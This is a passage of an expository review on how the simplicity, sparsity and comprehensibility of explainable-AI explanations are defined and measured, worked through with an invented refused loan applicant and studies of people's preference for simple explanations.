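# Simplicity, sparsity and comprehensibility of explanations: how they are measured, who wants them and what they cost

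## What makes an explanation simple, sparse or comprehensible

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that develops ways to tell people why a model produced an output or how the model works in general. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and a large model contains millions of numbers. Someone who wants to know why their loan application failed can't find out by reading those numbers, so XAI methods give them a separate account, called an explanation.

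People often ask for a simple explanation, which may mean one that has few parts, one whose parts fit together in a plain way, or one that the reader finds easy. If a model is small enough, such as a formula with three inputs and three weights, the reader can be shown the model itself. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call such a model its own best explanation. An explanation of a much larger model has to be simpler than the model, so it has to leave something out.

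### One refusal, four explanations

Dana, an invented loan applicant, earns £27,000, missed a card payment four months ago and has applied for credit three times in the past six months. The bank's model uses 40 features (inputs such as income or time since the last missed payment) to estimate the chance that she will repay. The bank lends if the estimate is 0.60 or higher. Dana's is 0.54, so the bank refuses her application.

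An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. Dana's might look like this:

| Item | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average score of all applicants | 0.74 |
| Last missed payment four months ago | −0.12 |
| Income of £27,000 | −0.06 |
| Three recent credit applications | −0.04 |
| Nine years at the same address | +0.03 |
| The other 36 features together | −0.01 |
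| Dana's score | 0.54 |

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 specialists what they use, and the specialists mentioned LIME and SHAP, two methods for producing attributions, most often. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of Dana's application, runs them through the model and fits a short linear formula to the results, with the copies nearest to her real application counting most. The weights in that formula are the attribution. The user decides beforehand how many features the formula may contain, and a fixed limit of this kind is called a sparsity budget.

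Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the average prediction, adds Dana's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. It averages each feature's changes over every possible order of the features, and these averages plus the average prediction add up exactly to her score. If the model is linear and the features are independent, the calculation simplifies to one multiplication per feature, its weight times the difference between Dana's value and the average. For example, if each £1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score and the average income is £33,000, Dana's income of £27,000 contributes −0.06.

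A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one, so that people can look at the simple one. The bank could train a small decision tree on the big model's outputs. Has the applicant missed a payment in the last 12 months? If not, approve; if so, approve only above £40,000. Suppose this tree agrees with the real model on 88 of every 100 past applicants. For the other 12 it is wrong about the model, and nothing in the tree shows which 12 they are. (LIME's little formula is also a surrogate, only one that holds near a single applicant. The forms overlap, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 papers that propose ways to measure explanations.)

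A short rule gives a sufficient condition and no weights. Dana's could be that the model refuses anyone with a missed payment in the last six months and an income under £30,000. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the rule-finding method Anchors, measures a rule's precision, which is how often the model's output stays the same for cases that meet the conditions, and its coverage, which is the share of cases that meet them. The method looks for the shortest rule with high precision. In a restaurant-review example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a rule requiring four words predicts a positive output with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. It doesn't apply to reviews that don't contain all four. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, treats Anchors as a boundary case because it doesn't give each feature a number.

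The last form is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change in the input for the output to change. Dana might be told, "Had your last missed payment been 14 months ago instead of four, you would have got the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with the example of an applicant on £30,000 who would have received a loan on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they add that several different counterfactuals may be more useful to a person than the single closest one, since some circumstances are easier to change than others. The explanation gives Dana one way she could have got the loan without showing her how the model works, which they argue she does not need to know.

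### Sparsity, simplicity and comprehensibility

Sparsity means using few of the available parts, and researchers usually measure it by counting the features with a non-zero weight. An attribution that uses only three of Dana's 40 features is sparse, and a computer can check this without human input.

The simplicity of an explanation depends on its structure as well as on how many features it uses. Two explanations can use the same three features, but one that adds up three contributions is plainly simpler than one that nests conditions: refuse after a recent missed payment, unless income exceeds £40,000, except where the applicant has made three credit applications. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected the formulas researchers use to measure simplicity. Besides simple counts, these include measures of how far a function departs from a straight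 line and of how many features recur in the inner and outer conditions of a nested rule. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that even a list of only the top few features needs distinctive scores. If five features each score 20 per cent, no feature stands out as the main reason.

Comprehensibility is how easily and correctly a given reader understands an explanation, so it depends on the reader as well as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues made this point when they presented LIME, writing that machine-learning practitioners may be able to understand a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another), while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

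An explanation can be sparse and simple in structure but still incomprehensible to its reader. Suppose Dana's letter gives three reasons for the refusal: revolving utilisation, principal component 4 and embedding dimension 17. These features mean nothing to her, although the engineer who built the model might understand all three. This is why LIME separates the features that a model uses from the ones that people see. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, while the explanation refers to the presence or absence of the words themselves.

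*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers test explanations, uses the term "covariate complexity" for whether the features in an explanation are concepts that people understand. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), a framework for explanations made of typical examples, scores covariate complexity separately from the number of examples shown. Expertise in the wrong field does not help either. Dhaini and colleagues record, among other difficulties, that of a language-processing engineer trying to interpret explanations about medical texts.

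A longer explanation can also be easier to understand. The bank might show Dana two anonymised past applications in full, one refused and much like hers, one approved and different mainly in its payment record. Together they contain 80 entries, compared with six or seven lines in the attribution. A reader unfamiliar with weighted features may still find it easier to compare two people than to interpret −0.12. Experiments would have to establish whether most readers do, since the definitions allow either answer.

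### Disagreement over the words

Not everyone accepts that these are separate properties. Dhaini and colleagues describe simplicity as "also referred to as sparsity or comprehensibility" and define it by how easily users understand an explanation, which makes one property with three names. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, keep two entries in their list of criteria. Compactness means giving only the necessary information without overwhelming the reader; comprehensibility means being easy to understand. The two can go together, they write, but compactness is more a matter of mental workload and does not guarantee ease of understanding. (Compactness is the usual word for brevity in surveys of the field. Dembinsky and colleagues prefer "parsimony".)

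Newer work has not settled how comprehensibility relates to simplicity. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) characterises the understandability of a counterfactual image by how few features change. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) applies the idea to molecules and measures understandability by the share of atoms and bonds that the counterfactual alters, so the score does not depend on the reader's expertise. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) grades written explanations of image classifications on separate scales for conciseness and comprehensibility. This separates an explanation's length from how easy it is to understand, but the top mark for comprehensibility is "no complexity", so structure and ease are still graded together.

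Subhash and colleagues found the same confusion across the literature, where papers use the same term for different quantities and also give one quantity several names. Their own usage shows how the confusion arises, because they define complexity as the cognitive effort a user must make and then acknowledge that the computable versions measure size in various ways.

Sparsity is a reasonable proxy for comprehensibility, because people can hold only so much in mind at once and counting an explanation's parts takes almost no time or money, unlike a study with human readers. But it is a mistake to define comprehensibility as sparsity, because only readers can show whether an explanation is understandable. Under that definition, a short explanation would count as comprehensible even if people misread it. Counting may not fully measure even brevity. *FunnyBirds* (2023), which presents a set of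 artificial bird images for testing explanation methods, leaves compactness out of its automatic tests in the belief that the size a computer measures differs from the size a person perceives.

### Faithfulness, completeness and plausibility

An explanation can be sparse, simple and perfectly clear to its reader, and false. Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Completeness is how much of what the model uses the explanation covers. If the bank sends Dana only the three largest contributions from her attribution, the numbers are right but 37 features have dropped out: the letter is faithful as far as it goes, and incomplete. A letter with all 40 features and invented weights would have the opposite fault. (Some authors use "completeness" for a stricter condition, that attributions match the change in the model's output exactly.)

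Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and LIME aims only to be accurate for cases close to the one being explained. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of research on systems that explain their own behaviour, places explanations somewhere between comprehensibility and completeness. It adds that leaving out too much also harms comprehension, because the reader no longer gets the essence of what happened.

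A wrong explanation can score higher for sparsity than a right one. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of an aerial image labelled "forest", in which trees fill nearly the whole frame. An explanation that put the relevance in one small patch was misleading, yet it got the higher sparsity score. An explanation can also be easy to understand but uninformative. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) points out that anyone can follow an "explanation" that just shows the unmodified input image, but it reveals nothing about the model.

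Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from faithfulness using the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. The generator's explanations sound like what a person would say, but they may not describe how the model worked. A generator trained on loan officers' letters could tell Dana that her income is too low for the sum she wants. She would probably believe it, even though the missed payment counted twice as much against her. According to the paper, being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination when an explanation has legal consequences. Plausibility also differs from comprehensibility, since Dana can understand a letter without believing it.

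People also cannot reliably spot the problem by eye. Dembinsky and colleagues note that when an explanation looks odd, the viewer cannot tell whether it is faulty or accurately reflects a faulty model.

### Who wants an explanation

A stakeholder is anyone with a reason to want an explanation. Liao and colleagues name the main groups as model developers, regulatory bodies, business owners, direct end-users and the people affected by decisions. For Dana's loan application, these would be the engineers who built the model, the authority that supervises the bank, the bank's managers, the loan officer who sees the score, and Dana.

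People want different things from an explanation of the same refusal. An engineer may be looking for an error like one that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, in which a patient's ID number turned out to predict the diagnosis. A list of features exposes that error only if it is long enough to include the ID. Wachter and colleagues set out three aims for explanations given to the person affected: to help them understand the decision, contest it, and know what to change next time. Dana may act on every item in her letter, so a false item could waste months of her time. Subhash and colleagues contrast someone in her position with a scientist studying protein interactions, who may prefer a few false leads to a missed discovery and will spend much more time on a long explanation.

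Such contrasts have led to a common claim that laypeople put simplicity first and developers put faithfulness first. Dhaini and colleagues write that laypeople typically prioritise simplicity more than developers do. Liao and colleagues suggest more tentatively that an engineer might demand faithfulness for debugging, while a layperson might give up some faithfulness for compactness. Neither passage reports a measurement.

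The claim doesn't specify what makes an explanation good, and there are three views on this. On the first, simpler explanations are better, so the bank should send Dana the single counterfactual sentence. On the second, faithfulness matters most, so the bank should send her all 40 rows or use a model small enough to print. On the third, what makes an explanation good depends on the reader and the task, so the bank should first find out whether Dana plans to appeal or to apply again.

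## How simplicity is measured

The bank needs a way to tell which of two explanations is simpler before it can act on any of these views. Some measures are formulas that a computer applies. Others rely on readers, who answer questions about the explanation, complete timed tasks or rate how hard they found it. The formulas take little effort to apply, but they often give conflicting results.

### Counting features and dividing up the total

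An attribution gives each feature i a number, φᵢ. The simplest measure of sparsity is how many of these numbers are nonzero, a count called the L0 norm and written ‖φ‖₀. If all 40 of Dana's features move her score, some only slightly, the count is still 40. Some researchers therefore count only the features above a threshold, and Dembinsky and colleagues also found work that repeats the count at many thresholds and reports the whole curve.

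Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, do without a threshold by looking at how the features divide up the total. Each feature's share is pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|, which is the size of its number divided by the sum of all the sizes. Signs drop out, so a feature that helped Dana counts as much as one that hurt her. They define the complexity of an explanation as the entropy of the shares:

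H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one feature accounts for the whole total. It reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d features have equal shares. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, also measures concentration, and under the name "sparseness" it runs in the opposite direction: a high value means a simple explanation. To compute it for n features, sort the shares from smallest to largest and take

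G = (1/n) Σ (2i − n − 1) pᵢ

The index is 0 when all features have equal shares. When one feature has the entire share, the index is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five features and approaches 1 as the number of features increases.

Here are the three measures for two invented attributions over the same five features. Attribution A has one dominant feature and four minor ones, while attribution C has three equally important features and two that contribute nothing.

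| | Attribution A | Attribution C | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | |
| Non-zero features | 5 | 3 | C |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.01 | 1.10 | A |
| Gini index | 0.54 | 0.40 | A |

A's entropy is the sum of 0.25 from the share of 0.70, 0.46 from the two shares of 0.10, and 0.30 from the two shares of 0.05. C's entropy is ln 3. For the Gini index with five features, the multipliers from the smallest share to the largest are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The weighted sum is 2.7 for A and 2.0 for C. Dividing each sum by five gives the Gini indices in the table.

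The measures disagree because a share of 0.05 adds as much to the count as a share of 0.70, whereas entropy and the Gini index depend on how concentrated the total is. Raising e to the power of H gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy. That number is 3 for C and about 2.7 for A, even though A has five features. The count also changes with the threshold. With a threshold just above 0.10, A has one feature and C still has three, so their ranking by count reverses.

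The right ranking depends on how people read. If Dana goes through every line, she has to read five lines for A and only three for C. If she wants the main reason for the refusal, only A gives one. The formulas don't determine which ranking is right, and Subhash and colleagues warn that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity.

Entropy and the Gini index can also rank attributions differently. Suppose one attribution splits its total evenly between two of five features, while another gives 0.82 to one feature and 0.045 to each of the other four. The even split is simpler by entropy (0.69 against 0.72) but less sparse by the Gini index (0.60 against 0.62). The Gini index also changes with the number of unused features. If A and C covered all 40 of Dana's features, with zeros for the other 35, their entropies would stay the same, but their Gini indices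 would rise to 0.94 and 0.93. Gini indices are therefore not comparable between a model with five features and one with 40.

Entropy is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) applies it to the top few items of each explanation and averages the result over a dataset. The number of items varies by input because it depends on how many explanations one of the compared methods produces.

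An explanation can have a perfect entropy score and still be bad. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method attributes a prediction entirely to the first of two features, with a value of −1, and another attributes it entirely to the second, with a value of +1. Both explanations have zero entropy, the best possible score, but they contradict each other completely. Averaging them gives −0.5 and 0.5, which has the highest entropy possible with two features. To avoid this increase, Bhatt and colleagues propose search procedures that combine several explanations without letting the entropy rise above that of the originals.

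Other forms of explanation have their own measures. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest counting the words or sentences in a text explanation, and the number of examples in an explanation made of examples. For heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered, researchers have measured the smallest box that encloses the highlighted area and the total difference between neighbouring pixels. Some use the file size in bytes, assuming that a sparse explanation compresses well.

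### Rules, trees and counterfactuals

For a decision tree, the usual measures are its depth (the longest chain of questions from top to bottom), its number of nodes and its number of leaves. The bank's small tree checks missed payments and then, for some applicants, income. It has three leaves and a depth of two. It can be written as three rules with five conditions in total.

Subhash and colleagues collect several such measures for sets of rules: the number of rules, the most conditions in any one place, the total number of conditions with repeats included, and the number of distinct outer conditions when rules are nested. A change can improve one measure and worsen another. Replacing one rule of six conditions with three rules of three conditions each halves the most conditions in any one rule but raises the total from six to nine. The result also depends on whether the measure covers the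 whole tree or one person's path through it. Dana's refusal takes two conditions to explain, while the decision for an applicant with no missed payments takes only one.

Redundancy is a separate matter from length. Suppose the bank has these two rules:

- Refuse anyone with a missed payment in the last six months and an income under £30,000.
- Refuse anyone with a missed payment in the last 12 months and an income under £25,000.

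Dana, on £27,000, falls under only the first rule, but an applicant on £24,000 who missed a payment four months ago falls under both and gets the same reason twice. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish two measures of this repetition. Input overlap is how often more than one rule covers the same case, and rule overlap is how many rules share the same or nearly the same conditions. High input overlap can also be a sign of a worse problem, that two rules give opposite answers for the same case.

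For a counterfactual explanation, sparsity is the number or fraction of features that change. Dana's sentence about a missed payment 14 months ago changes one feature, so it scores 1. Researchers usually also report proximity, which is how much the features change. Because features can have different units, such as months and pounds, researchers often weight each change, for example by dividing it by the typical spread of that feature among applicants.

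Sparsity and proximity can favour different advice. Suppose the typical spread is ten months for time since the last missed payment, £10,000 for income and two for recent credit applications. Moving the missed payment back by ten months is then a total change of 1.0. If Dana could also have got the loan with £4,000 more income and one application fewer, the total change would be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The single change is sparser, but the pair is closer to her real application. Dembinsky and colleagues found 25 papers with measures of this sort and note that the choice of distance measure affects the result considerably.

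### Effective complexity

None of the measures described so far requires access to the model, so a false explanation can score well. An uninformative one can too. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of an explanation that names the same concept for every input, which is as brief as an explanation can be but tells the reader almost nothing.

Effective complexity deals with this by tying size to faithfulness. It is the smallest number of features that an explanation can keep while staying within a set error. Subhash and colleagues take the definition from Nguyen and Martínez, and in symbols it is the smallest k for which

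E[ L( f(x), f(x′) ) ] < ε

Here f is the model and x is the real input. The altered input x′ keeps the k features that the explanation ranks highest, and its other features vary as they plausibly would given those k. L measures the gap between the model's outputs on x and x′, E averages that gap over the variations, and ε is the tolerance.

If we fix only Dana's missed payment and let the other 39 features vary, the model's scores might differ from her real score of 0.54 by 0.09 on average. Also fixing her income reduces the gap to 0.05, adding her recent credit applications reduces it to 0.03, and adding her years at the same address reduces it to 0.01. The effective complexity is then three at a tolerance of 0.04 and four at a tolerance of 0.02. A tolerance above 0.06 would make little sense, because a gap of that size is enough to turn her refusal into an approval.

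The result depends on a tolerance that someone has to choose and on how the free features vary. A high value may mean that the model uses many features, or that the explanation ranked them badly, in which case it takes a long list to include the ones that matter. Still, unlike a plain count, the measure can't be lowered just by deleting lines from the explanation.

### Testing readers

Tests of comprehension give people an explanation and a task. The most direct task is to answer questions about the explanation itself. For example, a loan officer might be shown the bank's small tree and asked what it recommends for someone with no missed payments and an income of £20,000. An officer who reads the tree correctly will answer "approve".

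A different task, which researchers call simulatability, is to predict the model's output using the explanation. The tree agrees with the model on only 88 of every 100 past applicants, so an officer who applies it flawlessly to all of them gets every question about the tree right but 12 per cent of the questions about the model wrong. A poor result in a prediction test can therefore come from a confused reader or an unfaithful explanation, and the researcher needs questions about the explanation to tell which.

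Response time is objective and easy to record online, but it is hard to interpret alone, since a reader may finish quickly because the explanation was clear or because they gave up. Ratings of ease or mental effort, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, capture how hard the task felt, but people can find an explanation easy and still misread it. Studies therefore often combine these measures. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, recorded cognitive load (the amount of mental resources a task takes up), task performance and task time for 271 prospective physicians.

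In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) also measured how well people remember an explanation. After studying charts that explained a model of house prices, participants redrew the curves on empty axes and then matched feature names to unlabelled charts. With the explanation back on screen, they also answered counterfactual questions about how much the price would change if a feature changed from one value to another. To score the drawings, the researchers turned each person's curves into a working model and ran it on houses not used in training. They compared its outputs with those of the explanation to measure how well the person remembered the explanation, and with real prices to measure how much the person now knew about house prices. Someone who memorises an inaccurate explanation perfectly will do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

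### Estimating how hard an explanation is to read

Running such tests on every explanation would be slow, so some researchers try to estimate the mental work from the explanation's contents. One unit is the cognitive chunk, a new concept that the reader must hold in mind. Subhash and colleagues trace this unit to Narayanan and colleagues, who counted the chunks, lines, terms and repeated terms in sets of rules.

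Suppose the bank calls an applicant "strained" if they have either a missed payment or three credit applications in the past six months. Its rule can then be "refuse strained applicants with an income under £30,000". The rule is shorter than it would be with the definition written out, and each reuse of the word saves more space. But the reader now has to remember what "strained" means, and counting the rule's conditions doesn't measure that effort.

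Abdul and colleagues apply the idea to charts. Their explanations come from generalised additive models (GAMs), which predict an outcome by adding up one curve per feature, so a reader sees a grid of line graphs. Earlier research on graph reading found that people take longer to read a line when its trend reverses. Abdul and colleagues therefore divide each curve into visual chunks at its peaks and troughs, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. The estimated load is the number of curve chunks, plus a weight α for each straight-line graph and a weight β for each bar in a bar chart.

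To find the weights, they timed people. Each participant studied one of 27 versions of the house-price explanation, with 4, 8 or 12 features and anything from none to all of them curved. The instructions warned that the charts would disappear before the questions. The researchers then fitted the logarithm of reading time to the contents of the charts. Each curve chunk added 0.039, each bar 0.048 and each straight-line graph 0.071. (The paper also reports α = 1.83 and β = 0.686. The value for β appears to take a straight-line graph as its unit; relative to a curve chunk, as the formula requires, it would be about 1.2.)

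With these weights, explanations of equal sparsity can differ in load. Four features have a load of 0.19 as bars and 0.28 as straight-line graphs. Two curves of three chunks each plus two bars have a load of 0.33, less than the 0.38 for eight bars. This fits one of the paper's main ideas, that one informative curve may be worth more to a reader than several separate weights.

The evidence for the weights is modest. The fitted formula, which also included age and accuracy of recall, accounted for about a third of the variation in reading time (R² = 0.34). Curved graphs in the study mostly had a similar number of chunks, so the data can't cleanly separate the time added by another turning point from the time added by another graph. In the raw fit, extra chunks went with slightly shorter reading times once the number of graphs was held constant. Of the 1,318 people who attempted the survey,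 only 305 passed a screening that included a test of chart reading, so the weights describe people who are good with charts and may not apply to Dana.

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) relates features of the curves, such as the number of peaks and troughs, to the cognitive load readers perceive. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a cognitive model to compare how well people understand different forms of explanation.

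### Whether the features mean anything

All of these estimates assume that the reader knows what the features are. An attribution with a single line has zero entropy even if that line reads "principal component 4". *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a questionnaire about the features. Its example is also a refused loan. An applicant told that their "income" and "character" were too low will understand the first but may have no idea what the second refers to.

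The researchers began with items from earlier research and revised them with six experts, two small focus groups of laypeople and a pilot study of 89 people. Then 1,440 adults each rated three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending, using a five-point agreement scale. The features included credit score, debt, total cholesterol and tumour stage. The researchers used half of the sample to find which items belong together and the other half to check the result.

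The result was two questionnaires, one with eight items for numerical features and one with nine for categorical features. The first part of each measures whether people know what the feature represents and how to read its values, with items such as "I know what this feature measures". The second measures whether they think the feature is a sensible input for the prediction. A version that merged the two parts fitted the data much worse, so knowing what a feature means and accepting it as a reason are at least partly separate.

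One of the three items in the second part is "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". Dana could understand what her postcode is and how the bank uses it, but still think that unfair. Her low rating would then count as poor understanding. The researchers had rejected a focus-group suggestion to ask about fairness because it had nothing to do with understanding, but they still included a fairness item in the final questionnaire.

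The scale also records what people believe they understand. Someone may wrongly believe they know what a credit score measures, and none of the scale's items would reveal the mistake. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the scores as averages for a group of users. A bank could collect them before training a model and then favour features its customers say they understand. That use is more convincing than treating a high score as proof of comprehension.

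### How parsimony came to stand for understanding

Most papers that introduce an explanation method do not test it with users. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* examined 312 such papers from 2014 to 2020. One in five tested the method with users, and one in three offered only examples that looked convincing.

The usual argument for measuring simplicity with a formula is that people can hold only a limited amount in mind. Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 papers that propose some measure of an explanation's size. Their framework includes parsimony, which means that an explanation is as brief and concise as possible, as a proxy for ease of understanding. They leave out general understandability because no formula can compute it.

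They acknowledge that parsimony is a proxy and that only an evaluation with people can establish whether an explanation is interpretable. They also point out that few measures come with a threshold that separates good from bad, so nobody can say whether an entropy of 1.01 is simple enough for Dana.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* collects several reasons from the literature to avoid user studies. The studies take time and money, online platforms often pay participants badly, and the results are rarely replicable. Some critics add that users favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so user studies penalise methods that reflect the model better. This objection is strong against ratings of ease or satisfaction, but weaker against tests in which people predict what the model does, since a pleasant but false explanation would lead them to wrong answers.

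The same review reports a sensible compromise from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who hold that formulas work best once user studies have shown that people can interpret the class of model being measured. For example, a researcher could use tree depth to compare two decision trees after experiments had shown that people like the intended readers can follow trees of that size. An entropy score for a new kind of attribution would lack this support, because no study would have tested whether people can interpret such attributions.

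Dembinsky and colleagues also object that many methods now optimise the same quantity that researchers later use to judge them. If the bank's software searches for counterfactuals that change as few features as possible, it will get a good sparsity score by construction, whether or not Dana understands the letter.

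## The view that simpler explanations are better explanations

A feature count or an entropy score can show that one letter to Dana is simpler than another, but not that it is better. The case for preferring the simpler letter draws on a principle much older than machine learning, an argument from probability, and two decades of experiments on how people choose between explanations.

The view that simpler explanations are better is known as Ockham's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes it as a group of principles that all treat a theory's simplicity as a virtue. Ockham's own wording was that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Isaac Newton turned this into a rule that scientists should admit only causes that are "both true and sufficient to explain their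 appearances" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His reason was that "Nature is pleased with simplicity".

### Why fewer causes can be more probable

Few people today would defend the razor by appealing to what pleases nature. The modern defence uses probability. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, illustrate it with a plane crash. Either the landing system failed (A), or the wings and the engine both failed (B and C). Bayes' theorem compares the two explanations:

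P(A | crash) / P(B,C | crash) = [P(A) / P(B,C)] × [P(crash | A) / P(crash | B,C)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, which is how much more common A is than B and C together before considering the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much better A predicts the evidence than B and C do. Suppose each failure happens once in 1,000 flights, independently of the others, and either explanation would make a crash certain. A has a prior probability of 1/1,000, while B and C together have 1/1,000,000. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the single failure is 1,000 times more probable than the double failure.

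The simpler explanation's advantage depends on the probabilities. If the landing system failed only once in ten million flights, the double failure would be ten times more probable. Evidence can also reverse the advantage. Johnson and colleagues add black smoke from the engine, and suppose that a crash with smoke has a probability of only 1/10,000 if the landing system failed but is certain if the wings and engine failed. The odds in favor of a landing system failure then fall from 1,000:1 to 1:10 (1,000 × 1/10,000), making the complex explanation more probable.

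Another argument for simplicity is that complex explanations can fit noise. Suppose the bank plots repayment rates against income for ten groups of customers. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through all ten points, including any bumps caused by a few unlucky customers, and may then predict an eleventh group badly. A straight line misses most of the points but may predict the new group better. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) cites several statistical criteria that address this problem by initially favouring simpler hypotheses. A complex hypothesis can still overtake a simple one as data accumulate.

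The strongest version of the view is that simplicity is a good guide to truth when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Someone who knows only that causes are rare and the data are noisy should start with the simple explanation and give it up when the evidence requires a more complex one.

### Diagnosing an alien

Lombrozo tested whether people prefer simpler explanations. In her Experiment 1, 48 students imagined being doctors on an alien planet, and some of them had a patient with two symptoms, sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, while two others cause only one each. The names were invented to keep students from relying on medical knowledge. Of these students, 96 per cent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. The remaining students chose between two single diseases, and 92 per cent of them picked the more common one.

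Of those who chose the simple explanation, 39 per cent gave probability as their reason and another 39 per cent said one disease was enough to explain both symptoms. Only 17 per cent mentioned simplicity. But the students had no figures for how common the diseases were. If they assumed all three were equally rare, choosing one disease over two was just good reasoning.

Experiment 2 therefore told 144 participants how many aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, 225 had a disease that causes only the first, and 210 had a disease that causes only the second. If the last two diseases are independent, the proportion of aliens with both is 225/750 × 210/750 = 0.084, or 63 aliens. The two-disease explanation is then slightly more probable than the one-disease explanation, at odds of about 5:4. In other versions, it was up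 to ten times more probable. Experiment 3 repeated four of these versions with 108 new participants, who saw slides of individual aliens testing positive or negative instead of reading the totals.

| Odds of one disease to two | Chose one disease, written figures | Chose one disease, slides |
|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1:2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 39% | 41% |

People responded to the frequencies, but they needed disproportionate evidence before they gave up the simple explanation. Lombrozo estimates that participants in Experiment 2 behaved as if one disease was initially about four times more probable than two. For example, when the frequencies gave odds of 1:2 for one disease, multiplying by four gives 2:1 in its favour, or 67 per cent, which is the share who chose it. The estimate treats the share of people choosing an explanation as the probability that the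 group gives it. A reasoner who always picked the likelier explanation would switch completely at even odds, so the factor of four describes the group and not any one student.

Choosing the simple explanation also affected what people remembered. After making their diagnosis, participants in Experiment 3 estimated how common each disease was. When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable, those who had chosen the single disease put its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while those who had chosen the pair put it at 8 per cent. The true figure was about 7 per cent.

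Most of the preference for the simpler explanation disappeared when Lombrozo made the probabilities easy to compare. In Experiment 2, 61 per cent of participants chose the single disease at odds of 2:3. In Experiment 4, she also told people that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, and only 17 per cent chose the single disease. A separate group wasn't given that figure but was asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one, and 46 per cent of them chose the single disease. People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they don't have, and most stop when they are told the probability.

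### Which causes people count

Lombrozo counted every cause, but the count becomes ambiguous when one cause produces another. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) distinguish node simplicity, which depends on how many causes an explanation mentions, from root simplicity, which depends on how many of those causes it leaves unexplained.

In one of their examples, Billy is tired and has been losing weight. One possible explanation is that he developed insomnia and a poor appetite independently. Another is that depression caused both. The first explanation has two causes, both of them roots, while the second has three causes but only one root. Node simplicity therefore favours the first, and root simplicity favours the second.

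Pacer and Lombrozo asked participants to choose between explanations involving alien diseases with the same structure. In their first experiment, 83 per cent preferred the explanation with three diseases and one root. In a second condition, one disease could lead to another in a chain, so both explanations had one root, and 44 per cent chose the longer one. If people preferred fewer causes, most would have chosen the shorter explanation in both conditions. Only 36 people were left after the reading checks, but an experiment with 291 people found the same pattern. Even when given information about frequencies, people in the three-disease condition behaved as if the explanation with one root had a prior probability of 0.69.

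Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that root causes are a compact way to store and pass on information. Someone who knows that Billy is depressed can predict his insomnia and poor appetite, and knows where to intervene. If this is right, the preference should be stronger when the root cause produces its effects more reliably. It was stronger in such cases in a further experiment with 117 people.

These results create a problem for anyone who cites them in favour of sparse explanations. Suppose Dana lost her job in the spring. "You lost your job, so you missed a payment and applied for more credit" has three parts and one root, while "You missed a payment and applied for more credit" has two parts and two roots. The second is simpler by feature count, but these experiments suggest that people would prefer the first. The first might also be a poor explanation of the refusal. If employment isn't one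 of the model's 40 features, it explains what happened to Dana but misdescribes what the model used.

### Causes that are absent

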